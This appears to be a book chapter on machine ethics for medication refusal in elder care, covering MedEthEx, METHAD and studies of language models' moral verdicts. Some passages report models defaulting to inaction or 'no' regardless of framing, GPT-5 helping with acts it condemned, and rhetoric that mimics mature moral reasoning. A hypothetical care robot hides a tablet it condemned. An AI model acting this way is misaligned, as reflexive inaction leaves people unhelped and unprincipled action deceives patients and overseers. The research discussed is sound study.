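The numbers stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows what each duty contributes to the verdict. In case 1, autonomy contributes 3 towards accepting the refusal, and the other two duties each contribute 4 against it.

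Anderson and colleagues thought that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, though simpler, could not express how the duties are related. The table supports this. If the weights are x, y and z, with z for autonomy, Case 1 requires 3z to be greater than 4x + 4y. Case 3 requires 2x + 2y to be greater than 2z, and therefore 4x + 4y to be greater than 4z. Together they require 3z to be greater than 4z, which is impossible if z is positive. The ethicists treat full autonomy as decisive, although it adds only one point in this coding.

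The team used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Here, a positive example is a pair of actions in the right order, such as accepting over trying again in case 1, and a negative example is the same pair reversed. The program starts from the hypothesis that any action is preferable to any other, then revises it until it covers the four correct pairs and none of the reversed ones.

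MedEthEx ended up with four clauses. Let ΔN, ΔB and ΔA be one action's values for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus the other action's. The first action is preferable if at least one of these clauses is true:

- ΔA ≥ 3
- ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

The published clauses also include limits of −4, which make no difference because nothing can score lower. Under these clauses, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some harm or mean losing a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept the refusal.

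With three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy, this dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The program was trained on four of them, and the Andersons report that its verdicts on the other 14 matched the consensus of ethicists. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the four training cases are enough to settle 12 of the others. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should surely accept one with less serious consequences, which settles eight. The same kind of reasoning settles four more. The training cases do not settle the remaining two, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient risks mild or severe harm but would lose no benefit. The program's verdict in both was "try again".

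Anderson and colleagues think their principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, because the principle allows a worker to challenge a refusal over a small harm but not over a small lost benefit. The program learned the part about small benefits from the ethicists' verdict on the virus case, but it guessed the part about small harms, because no training case showed that a small harm is enough by itself. A more cautious program could have counted a small harm only when the patient would also lose some benefit, while still treating a large lost benefit as enough by itself, and it would have fitted all four training cases equally well. Any support for Ross therefore comes from the ethicists who approved the guess, not from what the program learned.

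Some of the training verdicts are debatable too. In the virus case, the doctor could tell the patient that the rumours are false and then respect his choice, but the coding doesn't include this option. The chemotherapy case may not belong in the set, because the dilemma is supposed to concern competent patients. A man who ignores clear evidence that he has cancer may not appreciate his situation, much like the woman who made plans for when her gangrenous feet had healed. If he lacks decision-making capacity, someone else should decide for him.

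### The tablet case in numbers

MedEthEx cannot evaluate the yoghurt option, because it compares only trying again with accepting the refusal. It also assumes that the patient is competent, which is uncertain tonight. Suppose the woman is competent, but her confusion makes her refusal less than fully autonomous. Accepting the refusal then scores +1 for autonomy, and trying again scores −1. If the tablet would also make her feel somewhat better, trying again scores +1 for beneficence, and accepting scores −1.

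The remaining principle is non-maleficence. Missing one dose carries a small risk, and the nurse who enters the case has to decide whether that risk amounts to probable harm.

| How the nurse codes the case | Try again | Accept | Try again minus accept | MedEthEx's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight, harm unlikely | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 2, −2 | Accept |
| Tonight, some harm likely | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, −2 | Try again |
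| Third evening, severe harm likely | 2, 1, −1 | −2, −1, 1 | 4, 2, −2 | Try again |
| Third evening, refusal fully autonomous | 2, 1, −1 | −2, −1, 2 | 4, 2, −3 | Accept |

In the top row, no clause supports trying again. Reversing the signs gives 0, −2 and 2, which satisfies the second clause, so the verdict is to accept. In the next row, the third clause applies and the verdict is to try again. These two rows have the same numbers as the virus and chemotherapy cases. They describe the same woman and differ only in the nurse's judgement about the word "likely".

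On the third evening, the verdict depends entirely on autonomy. If the nurse thinks the woman is still confused, she should try again. If she thinks the woman is clear-headed and means her refusal, she should accept it, however dangerous. This seems right, and it is an achievement for such a small program. But the nurse has done the hardest part by judging the woman's state of mind, and MedEthEx only derives the verdict from that judgment.

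The program also works quite well for the woman who refuses her heart tablet because it is pink instead of white, whose case needed a special rule in a system of default rules. In MedEthEx, her mistake makes the refusal less than fully autonomous, so the nurse should try again if a missed dose is likely to do some harm. But if no harm is likely and the benefit is small, MedEthEx would leave her mistaken belief uncorrected, as it does for the man with the virus.

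MedEthEx helped with the coding by asking users a series of questions and converting their answers into numbers. Anderson and colleagues drew on ethicists' knowledge to design the questions, which probably makes different users' numbers more alike, though someone still has to answer the questions. The team saw this need for human input as a reason to begin with an adviser, since people could supply facts that a machine would struggle to collect. An adviser could also let the user decide the cases on which ethicists disagree.

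### From an adviser to a robot

The Andersons then built EthEl, a prototype that acted on the principle. It reminded elderly patients to take their medicines and decided when to tell a doctor or other overseer that a patient had refused. The overseer entered the time a medicine was due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and the number of hours before that harm would occur, along with similar figures for the benefit of taking it. EthEl used these to calculate how the duties changed as the hours passed, and applied the MedEthEx principle with "notify the overseer" in place of "try again".

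EthEl would partly suit the tablet case, since it could remind the woman, accept a refusal that did little harm, and alert someone as the danger grew. But the inputs the Andersons describe are all about the medicine, and none records why the patient is refusing. Under the principle MedEthEx learned, no amount of harm justifies challenging a fully autonomous refusal. EthEl therefore seems to be designed on the assumption that no refusal is fully autonomous. A patient who had thought about her decision for years would set off the same alert as one who was confused by a new drug. This may be tolerable, since telling a nurse is much milder than pressing the patient, but the ethicists' verdicts were about pressing the patient.

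Anderson and Anderson's next system, GenEth, extended the method to other kinds of decision. In *GenEth*, they argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous machines. An ethicist discusses cases with the program, which uses inductive logic programming to find a principle that fits them all. The Andersons used it to develop a principle to guide a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in caring for elderly people. In what they called an Ethical Turing Test, ethicists agreed with GenEth's judgments on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. That is good agreement for a system built to reproduce ethicists' judgments, but it doesn't show that the judgments are right.

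In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the Andersons addressed whether a short list of duties could cover everything that matters. Susan Anderson said that, for the foreseeable future, machines would work in particular domains, each with a limited number of morally relevant features. She added that a machine would never have to work out whether a situation was a moral one, because its principle would rank all its actions, however trivial. Michael Anderson pointed out that people also have finite abilities and make mistakes. If two duties were so evenly balanced that the machine could not decide in time, he would let it choose either. He recalled the computer scientist Marvin Minsky telling Susan that "ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

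Susan Anderson's reply shows that a robot need not decide when to consult its principle. But the robot still needs a source for its numbers, and if it were alone with the mother, it would have to judge for itself how confused she was. The later section on noticing which facts matter covers that problem.

### METHAD and its weights

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that MedEthEx handled a fairly easy dilemma, since the law already gives competent patients the right to refuse treatment. They describe METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), a system meant for many more situations, including consent by minors, advance directives (written instructions for use if a person loses capacity), futile treatment and the withdrawal of treatment.

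METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network of nodes in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of beneficence, and has a value. Weighted connections join the nodes. A positive weight means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a negative weight means that it leads to less. At each step, every node that receives connections adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by its weight, and an S-shaped function turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In the usual notation:

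Aᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Aⱼ(t)), with f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here Aⱼ(t) is the value of node j at step t, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node j to node i, and k controls the steepness of f, a common S-shaped function. The steps repeat until the values stop changing. The output node's value is then the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections, but a five-node example with invented numbers is enough to show the method. The two inputs are the woman's capacity, fixed at 0.7, and the benefit of tonight's tablet, fixed at 0.3. Capacity feeds an autonomy node and benefit feeds a beneficence node, each with weight 0.5. The output node stands for giving the tablet. Beneficence supports it with weight 0.5, and autonomy opposes it with weight −0.75 because she is refusing. The autonomy, beneficence and output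 nodes start at 0, and k is 4.

- After one step, autonomy is f(0.5 × 0.7) = f(0.35) = 0.80, and beneficence is f(0.5 × 0.3) = f(0.15) = 0.65. The output is f(0) = 0.50, because nothing has reached it yet.
- After two steps, the output is f(0.5 × 0.65 − 0.75 × 0.80), which is about f(−0.28) = 0.25.
- After three steps nothing has changed, so the recommendation is 0.25, fairly strongly against giving her the tablet.

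If the benefit were 0.9 on the third evening, the output would rise to 0.33. If she were also so confused that her capacity was only 0.1, the output would reach 0.52, just in favour of giving the tablet despite her refusal. MedEthEx switches verdicts when a number crosses a limit, whereas the output of a fuzzy cognitive map changes gradually. Meier and colleagues wanted gradual change because ethics committees rarely treat matters as simply true or false. They also wanted a model that was easier to inspect than a large neural network, whose individual nodes usually have no recognisable meaning.

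### Turning the principles into questions

Meier and colleagues chose twenty inputs for METHAD after studying what usually matters in the discussions of clinical ethics committees. For beneficence, users estimate how much the treatment would improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. They also describe what would happen without the treatment, since another month of life may matter much more to some patients than to others. If possible, the patient moves a slider to show whether she would prefer a longer life or a better one. The questions on non-maleficence cover the size and likelihood of any harm and the patient's willingness to risk it.

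The questions on autonomy begin with the patient's age and decision-making capacity. As an experiment, METHAD adds "marginally capable" and "moderately capable" to the usual yes or no for capacity, so that a patient with limited capacity can still influence the recommendation. If the patient's capacity is impaired, users enter any advance directive and how well it applies to the decision. Failing that, they turn to the person who decides for her and enter how well that person knows her wishes. If nobody knows what she would want, METHAD is supposed to rely on the benefits and harms alone.

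METHAD suits the tablet case better than MedEthEx's coding does. It can record the mother's partial capacity and how well her daughter knows her, which matters more than how strongly the daughter feels. But METHAD advises only on whether to carry out a treatment. If the nurse entered hiding the tablet in yoghurt as the intervention, METHAD would treat this the same as handing the tablet over openly, because none of its questions concerns deception.

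Meier and colleagues left out justice because countries disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly. Users must therefore deal with questions such as cost themselves.

### How close it came to the ethicists

Meier and colleagues needed training cases with answers. They chose cases of the kind that go to ethics committees, and took them from published collections so that the habits of one hospital would not dominate. They rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because real clinical cases contain too much detail for them. Many of the chosen cases came with a preferred solution. For the rest, the ethicists at their institute predicted what a committee would most likely have recommended.

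A genetic algorithm found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them to make new sets, and occasionally changes some numbers at random. It repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving. The team had 69 cases and added variations that changed one input at a time so the algorithm could learn which inputs mattered.

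METHAD was trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the rest. Ten models were trained on each of three different splits. On average, the recommendations differed from the ethicists' answers by 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on new ones. If anything from 0.5 upwards counts as approval, METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the new ones.

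It disagreed with the ethicists on about one new case in four. It did best on patients' refusals of treatment, where it was right 92 per cent of the time, and was right only 60 per cent of the time on futile treatment. Its score on mental health was 27 per cent, but this means very little because the whole set had only three such cases. The percentages are also rough because an output of 0.55 counts as correct even if the ethicists' answer was 1.0, while 0.45 counts as wrong if their answer was 0.6.

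Meier and colleagues say that a gap in performance between training cases and new ones is normal for small datasets. It is also unsurprising here, because the algorithm trained on two thirds of the 69 cases, adjusting 54 weights to fit 46 original cases and their variations. With that many weights, it could easily match those cases for reasons that would not hold in others. Meier and colleagues accept that METHAD would need hundreds more cases, and say the study was only meant to show that the approach could work. That is fair, but the results are therefore little evidence of how METHAD would do on a ward.

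METHAD had difficulty with competent patients who refuse treatment that would help them greatly, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Its support for treating such patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, the right choice was a treatment with a large benefit and few side effects, and the algorithm had trouble learning that a competent refusal could outweigh those advantages. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

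Fixed weights failed on this same point in MedEthEx's four cases. A fuzzy cognitive map is more flexible than a single weighted sum and can learn to give autonomy priority, but a large enough benefit will still tend to outweigh anything else in a system that adds reasons together. MedEthEx got these cases right from the start because its first clause makes a fully autonomous refusal decisive, whatever the harm. But it could do this only because its makers had coded full autonomy as a separate value, whereas METHAD had to deal with people whose autonomy came in degrees.

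### Intuitions, or a summary of them

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that METHAD can only imitate ethics committees. They compare it with a program that looks for lung cancer in scans, which can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans in which radiologists saw nothing but a later diagnosis confirmed cancer. No comparable later result shows whether an ethics committee's verdict was right, so a program that learns from such verdicts will also learn the committee's mistakes.

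They suggest that Meier and colleagues could reply that if METHAD learned from many committees, the errors peculiar to each might cancel out, and its judgments might be better than any single committee's. This seems right, but it would not remove a mistake that most committees share. A system trained when doctors still tended to take refusals as a sign of incapacity would have learned to do the same, however many doctors it learned from.

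Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also argue that the training cases are too easy. Most people agree that an unconscious adult should have painful emergency surgery if it will probably save his life. It is much harder to say whether a child should have three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. An AI system that learned how to balance pain against benefit in the easy cases might be wrong to apply the same balance to the child. They acknowledge that Meier and colleagues could reply that hard cases have no single right verdict, and that METHAD could instead show which verdict each set of weights leads to. That would be useful to a committee, but a robot would still have to choose whether to give a patient a tablet or withhold it.

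The person who enters the numbers also affects the verdict. Meier and colleagues note that people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. A doctor who made this mistake would lower the score of life-sustaining treatment for a disabled patient, and METHAD could not detect the error. Meier and colleagues respond that patients can enter values jointly with staff, and they designed the questions so that people without medical training could follow them. This wouldn't help much with the mother, who may be too confused tonight to rate her own quality of life.

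They also acknowledge that a missing question can distort everything else. If METHAD had no question about whether a treatment makes life worse, it would learn to recommend an extra year of life even if the patient would spend it in agony. Users can add or remove nodes, but someone has to realise that a node is missing. METHAD has no node for deception, which matters a great deal in the tablet case, though not in most of its other cases.

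None of this shows that the systems lack intuitions, because a person's intuitions may also be a summary of many cases, as they are on Railton's account and, in a different way, on Sauer's. Whether a system has intuitions depends on how it reaches its verdicts and what it has learned from.

MedEthEx does not fit the definition of a moral intuition very well, because it reaches a verdict by proving that one action is preferable under its clauses, and it can cite the principle as justification. This is more like a nurse consulting the ward's policy than having an immediate feeling about the yoghurt, even though the policy came from ethicists' feelings about other cases. MedEthEx is also guided by a rule in Quine's sense, since changing a clause would change its verdicts.

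METHAD comes closer to moral intuition, because its output emerges from many small influences and no step in the calculation is an argument. It learned how strongly to favour a treatment, not how sure to be, though its output might look like a degree of confidence. An output of 0.5 could mean that the considerations balance, or that the case is unlike anything in the training set. A nurse facing such an unfamiliar case would probably feel out of her depth, and METHAD has nothing that corresponds to this feeling.

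Besides verdicts, the nurse has also learned from seeing what happened to patients who discovered a tablet in their food, and to patients whose refusals she accepted. These outcomes are weaker evidence than a later diagnosis, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, but they give her a way to find out that her teachers were mistaken. MedEthEx and METHAD had no way to do this. When METHAD was wrong about Jehovah's Witnesses, the ethicists noticed and supplied new cases. Both systems are therefore best understood as summaries of other people's intuitions.

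A summary can still be useful, for instance in the evening when no ethics committee is available. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also point out that people often don't know what produced their own moral intuitions. If a committee disagreed with METHAD's weights, it would have to explain which principle deserved more weight and why. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023), Meier and Hein, two of METHAD's creators, expect such systems only to support human judgment in the foreseeable future, for example in training medical students.

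The Andersons wanted to build machines that behaved better than people usually do. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson said that people are too prone to unethical behaviour to be the model, and that ethicists who know the domain should help work out its principles. Michael Anderson distrusted deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because such systems learn opaquely from unvetted data. He doubted that anyone could guarantee that they would behave ethically.

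Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose something nearer to what he feared, an AI system trained on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases, so that it picks up how people respond to intentions, harms, consent, fairness and relationships. They think it might then combine all the details of a long clinical case, which people find hard because they can attend to only a few at a time. They would first check that the judgments were robust and not just effects of the question's wording. Even then, the system might fail to apply what it had learned from simple cases to complicated ones, a doubt they also raise about METHAD.

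## How language models come to give moral verdicts

Before Demaree-Cotton and colleagues proposed training an AI system on ordinary people's moral judgments, Liwei Jiang and colleagues had built one called Delphi. Anyone could type an action into its website and get a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Today's language models can give such verdicts without a special collection of judgments to copy. They learn much of what people think about right and wrong from ordinary text, and their developers then adjust how they answer.

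### Two earlier attempts

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried a similar idea on a tiny scale in 2006 to test particularism, the view that Dancy defends. He trained small neural networks on descriptions of one person killing another or letting him die, along with the motive, the consequence and a verdict. The networks could then classify new cases, and Guarini concluded that a network could do this without explicit principles. But he thought that something like a principle was useful when a person notices that she has judged two similar cases differently and must change one of her verdicts.

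Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by taking a model that had already learned from text and training it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, collected mainly from American crowd workers. In their 2021 tests, people accepted up to 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger model without this extra training. Delphi could make some fine distinctions. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save your child was okay, and killing one to please your child was wrong. But a pleasant phrase could mislead it, and it approved of committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It had presumably learned that making people happy counts in favour of an act, but not the cases in which it doesn't. Its makers described it as a research prototype and published a journal version of the work in 2025.

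### What predicting text can teach

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a document begins "Hiding a patient's medicine in her food is", and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.4 and "sometimes" a probability of 0.2. If the next word is actually "sometimes", the model's error is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If it had given that word a probability of 0.9, the error would have been only about 0.1. Training changes the numbers inside the model slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The total error is:

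L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it.

This formula has no term for right or wrong. But people write constantly about what others should have done, in novels, court reports, advice columns and nursing textbooks, and a model that could not distinguish the acts people condemn would predict such writing badly. A model can better predict how a complaint about hidden medicine will continue if it tracks whether the patient had refused the medicine and whether she could decide for herself. Training on text therefore rewards sensitivity to many of the facts on which people's judgments depend.

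Training to predict text also rewards sensitivity to who is writing. A model that has only had this training has no settled verdict of its own. It might continue a geriatrician's article by condemning the yoghurt and an exasperated relative's post by defending it, and both could be good predictions. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care and sanctity. It found that popular language models leaned towards particular concerns. Deliberately chosen prompts could make a model display a different set, which affected what it did in other tasks.

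### What human feedback adds

Developers use feedback to narrow this range of voices. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, from which it predicts how likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gave a score of 2.0 to "ask a nurse to assess her" and 0.5 to "yes, hide it", it would predict that people prefer the first answer about 82 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned from text. After this training, the language model tends to answer like a single, fairly steady adviser, whoever is asking.

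It is hard to tell how much of a model's moral ability comes from this stage. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) gave several models a test that involves reading a dilemma and ranking the considerations that bear on it. Scores are higher for people who give more weight to general moral principles than to convention or self-interest. Averaged over eight dilemmas, GPT-3 scored 31.20, which was close to random, and GPT-4 scored 58.81. According to the paper, the later GPT models understood the instructions better, "presumably" because of human feedback. But GPT-4 was also more capable in other ways, and a model has to follow the instructions to do well on the test. Feedback may have mainly helped the later models use what they had already learned from text.

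Feedback has a serious weakness as moral training. The people who compare answers see what the model wrote, not how it got there, and they never meet the patient. If they can't tell a thoughtful answer from one that only sounds thoughtful, they will rate the two equally. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, proposes that the training that shapes a model's behaviour teaches it "moral ventriloquism", the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. Some of the models gave justifications typical of an advanced stage of moral development for choices typical of an early one. This mismatch supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since people also justify their choices in terms that flatter them.

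### What a written statement of principles adds

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also trains them on a written statement of principles, which it calls a constitution. The first version, which appeared in 2023 according to the news site Storyboard18, was a list of separate principles. Anthropic replaced it in January 2026 with a long document that explains its reasons, because it had come to believe that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to judge well in new situations. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, including to create artificial training data and to rank responses. A written principle can therefore affect which of two answers about the yoghurt the training favours.

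Anthropic's current text, *Claude's Constitution*, compares guiding a model with clear rules to cultivating judgment and values that it can apply in context. Rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate. But they cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment can adapt to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, with a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a biological weapons attack. Claude is supposed to respect these even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

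Part of Anthropic's argument is that training a model in one habit affects its other behavior. For example, if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a care robot that had learned to fetch a nurse at every refusal, however trivial, might become evasive about other things. Anthropic describes its view of how training spreads as its "present understanding", so it may change.

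The constitution also states that rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Hiding medicines arguably meets all three conditions, especially the last, because relatives would soon learn which stories persuade the robot. So a hospital could accept Anthropic's reasoning and still want a fixed rule about hiding medicine in yoghurt.

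Training a model on reasons resembles Sauer's account of human intuition, in which reasoning becomes habit, but it is uncertain whether the training works in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its constitution, which was written for general-access models. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a hospital robot might well run on a specialised model.

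Anthropic's constitution shapes a model's numbers during training, so editing it would not change the answers of models already trained. In Quine's terms, the constitution does not guide a trained model the way a printed table guides a pharmacist. But if the hospital puts its own policy into the model's prompt, the model predicts its answer from text that includes the policy, so changing the policy could change the next verdict.

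### Answering at once, and answering after reasoning

A model can give its verdict in the first few tokens of its answer, or it can write out its reasoning first, in which case the verdict depends partly on that text. One might think of the immediate answer as intuition and the reasoned one as reflection. If this is right, reasoning should change verdicts only occasionally, usually in difficult cases.

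Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models at a higher and a lower reasoning setting: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. He wrote 100 scenarios, asked each model for three answers per scenario at each setting, and compared the majority verdicts. Reasoning changed 1 per cent of the verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen.

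In instant mode, without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 included the footbridge case, harmless taboos and the torture of a suspect to find a ticking bomb. On these 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. But on four of the 79 scenarios, reasoning led one model to disagree with the rest.

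This fits the comparison with intuition and reflection only loosely. Even within one mode, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of the changes between modes may be due to chance. Madur notes that the gain in agreement would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. The models also differed in how much they reasoned, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude, about a sentence or two, to 2,639 for Qwen. Gemini's "instant" setting minimized its reasoning but did not turn it off. Claude's stable verdicts may reflect how little it reasoned, though this wouldn't explain Gemini, which used 532 tokens and changed its verdicts just as rarely.

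The models also labelled each verdict with the ethical theory behind it. Reasoning changed the label in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, and in every model it changed the label more often than the verdict. This fits Haidt's view that people's verdicts are more stable than the reasons they offer for them. But the labels also varied more than the verdicts when the mode stayed the same, so the difference may have little to do with reasoning.

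### Condemning harmless acts

Haidt's story of the brother and sister is the best-known example of moral dumbfounding, condemning an act without being able to give a reason. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 similar scenarios, in which someone breaks a taboo without harming anyone. The models' judgments were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, and they were less inclined to say that anyone should prevent the act. How wrong they judged an act to be depended on how bothersome it was rated, not on how harmful it seemed. The study treats these ratings as the counterpart of a person's emotional reaction and concludes that models reproduce the functional structure of human moral intuition.

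That conclusion is reasonable if "functional" means that the models' verdicts vary with the same things as people's. It doesn't follow that the models reach their verdicts in the same way. People who describe an act as disturbing also tend to call it wrong, and a model could learn this association from their writing. The models have probably also learned from articles about the best-known dumbfounding stories. Haidt's interviewees, moreover, ran out of reasons and kept their verdict anyway. A language model is a poor subject for a test that depends on this, because it can always continue the text with another plausible reason and so is unlikely to run out.

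The second part of the study tested what GPT-5 would do when it could act. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied when someone directly asked it to help carry them out. It always refused in a control scenario where the person openly meant harm. The study describes this gap between judgment and action as a central limitation of language models. But helping with a harmless act is only weak evidence that the disapproval was empty. A person might disapprove of a neighbour's plan to eat his dead dog and still tell him where to find a recipe, because it is his business and hurts nobody.

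The gap between what a model answers and what it does would matter much more on the ward. A robot might condemn hiding the tablet when someone asks for its opinion, then stir the tablet into the yoghurt when the daughter asks for help. She means no harm, so her request would lack the clear malice that made GPT-5 refuse. The experiment doesn't show that a model would behave this way with a patient who has refused her medicine, but it is a good reason to test the robot's actions as well as its answers.

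### Doing nothing, and answering no

People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency that psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models share it. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes how they compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the interests of others, but preferred inaction more strongly in moral dilemmas. A second study, with 490 people, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was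 phrased, while people did not.

These models are now old, but Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) test newer ones more systematically in *OMIT the Action*. They present each dilemma twice, reversing what will happen if nobody intervenes. In their example, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In one version, a friend is waiting to be told whether to put the deer down, and the question is whether to tell him to. In the other, he is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who objects to killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". Anyone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

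The tablet case can be turned into a similar pair. In one version, a care assistant will hide the tablet in the yoghurt only if the robot asks him to. In the other, he will hide it unless the robot stops him. A robot that answers "no" both times, declining to ask him in the first version and to stop him in the second, has no consistent view about hiding tablets. Whether the woman unknowingly swallows hers then depends on what the assistant already planned to do.

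Lee and colleagues began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and had a language model rewrite them in pairs. They then had a model answer each pair in the role of five moral philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the five consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The eight main models answered "no" to both versions in 6 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In each of the three families where they compared two sizes, the larger model did this less often. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for example, the small model did it in 49 per cent of cases and the large one in 11 per cent.

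A model with a low rate of double inaction can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6 per cent, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 23 per cent of cases, more than any other model. It would both ask for the deer to be killed and stop the killing. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases they expected to bring out the bias. In a random sample from all the usable pairs, the average was about 17 per cent instead of 30.

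Five other models did better on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction both times in 18 per cent of the selected cases, Grok 4.3 in 12 per cent and GLM-4.6 in 25 per cent. The preference for inaction therefore persists in models people were using in 2026, but it is usually weaker than in the small models. None of the models studied was among the most capable available by autumn 2026, so these figures may not apply to the best current systems.

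There are two reasons to be careful about calling this an omission bias. First, "no" means doing nothing in every pair, so a model that tends to answer "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. Cheung and colleagues' second study suggests that both tendencies exist. Second, some people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might answer "no" twice on principle. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not make action morally better than inaction. But that principle is a weak defence in the yoghurt case, because a robot that thought the deception wrong could prevent it by speaking up.

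Simple rewording seems to cause less trouble than reversing what happens by default. In Madur's experiment, each model received ten scenarios in two equivalent wordings, and none changed its verdict on more than one of them, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs is too few to give a precise rate. He also used ten scenarios in three versions that varied details such as a person's race, age or religion. The models were inconsistent on one to three of these without reasoning, and on one each with reasoning. These small tests suggest that the models of 2026 are fairly robust to wording, but Madur didn't test the reversal that Lee and colleagues studied.

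Lee and colleagues also tried several ways of making their eight main models reason. The table gives average rates on the 218 pairs.

| What the model did | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Reasoned step by step, then answered | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Stated a moral principle, then applied it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
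| Gave a tentative answer, argued against it, then answered again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Gave a tentative answer, imagined the default reversed, then answered again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Models did better when they reasoned before answering and worse when they reasoned afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to prefer inaction when it is uncertain, and that its later reasoning may rationalise that answer. This resembles Haidt's account of how people make moral judgments. The finding also means that asking a robot to double-check its first answer could be worse than not asking.

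Stating a principle first helped most of the models, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 49 to 90 per cent inaction. Step-by-step reasoning reduced double inaction by 16 percentage points, but only about half of that was a real improvement, because consistent answers rose by 8 points and the other 8 became double action. A model that used to leave the yoghurt alone in both versions might now interfere in both, which is no more coherent.

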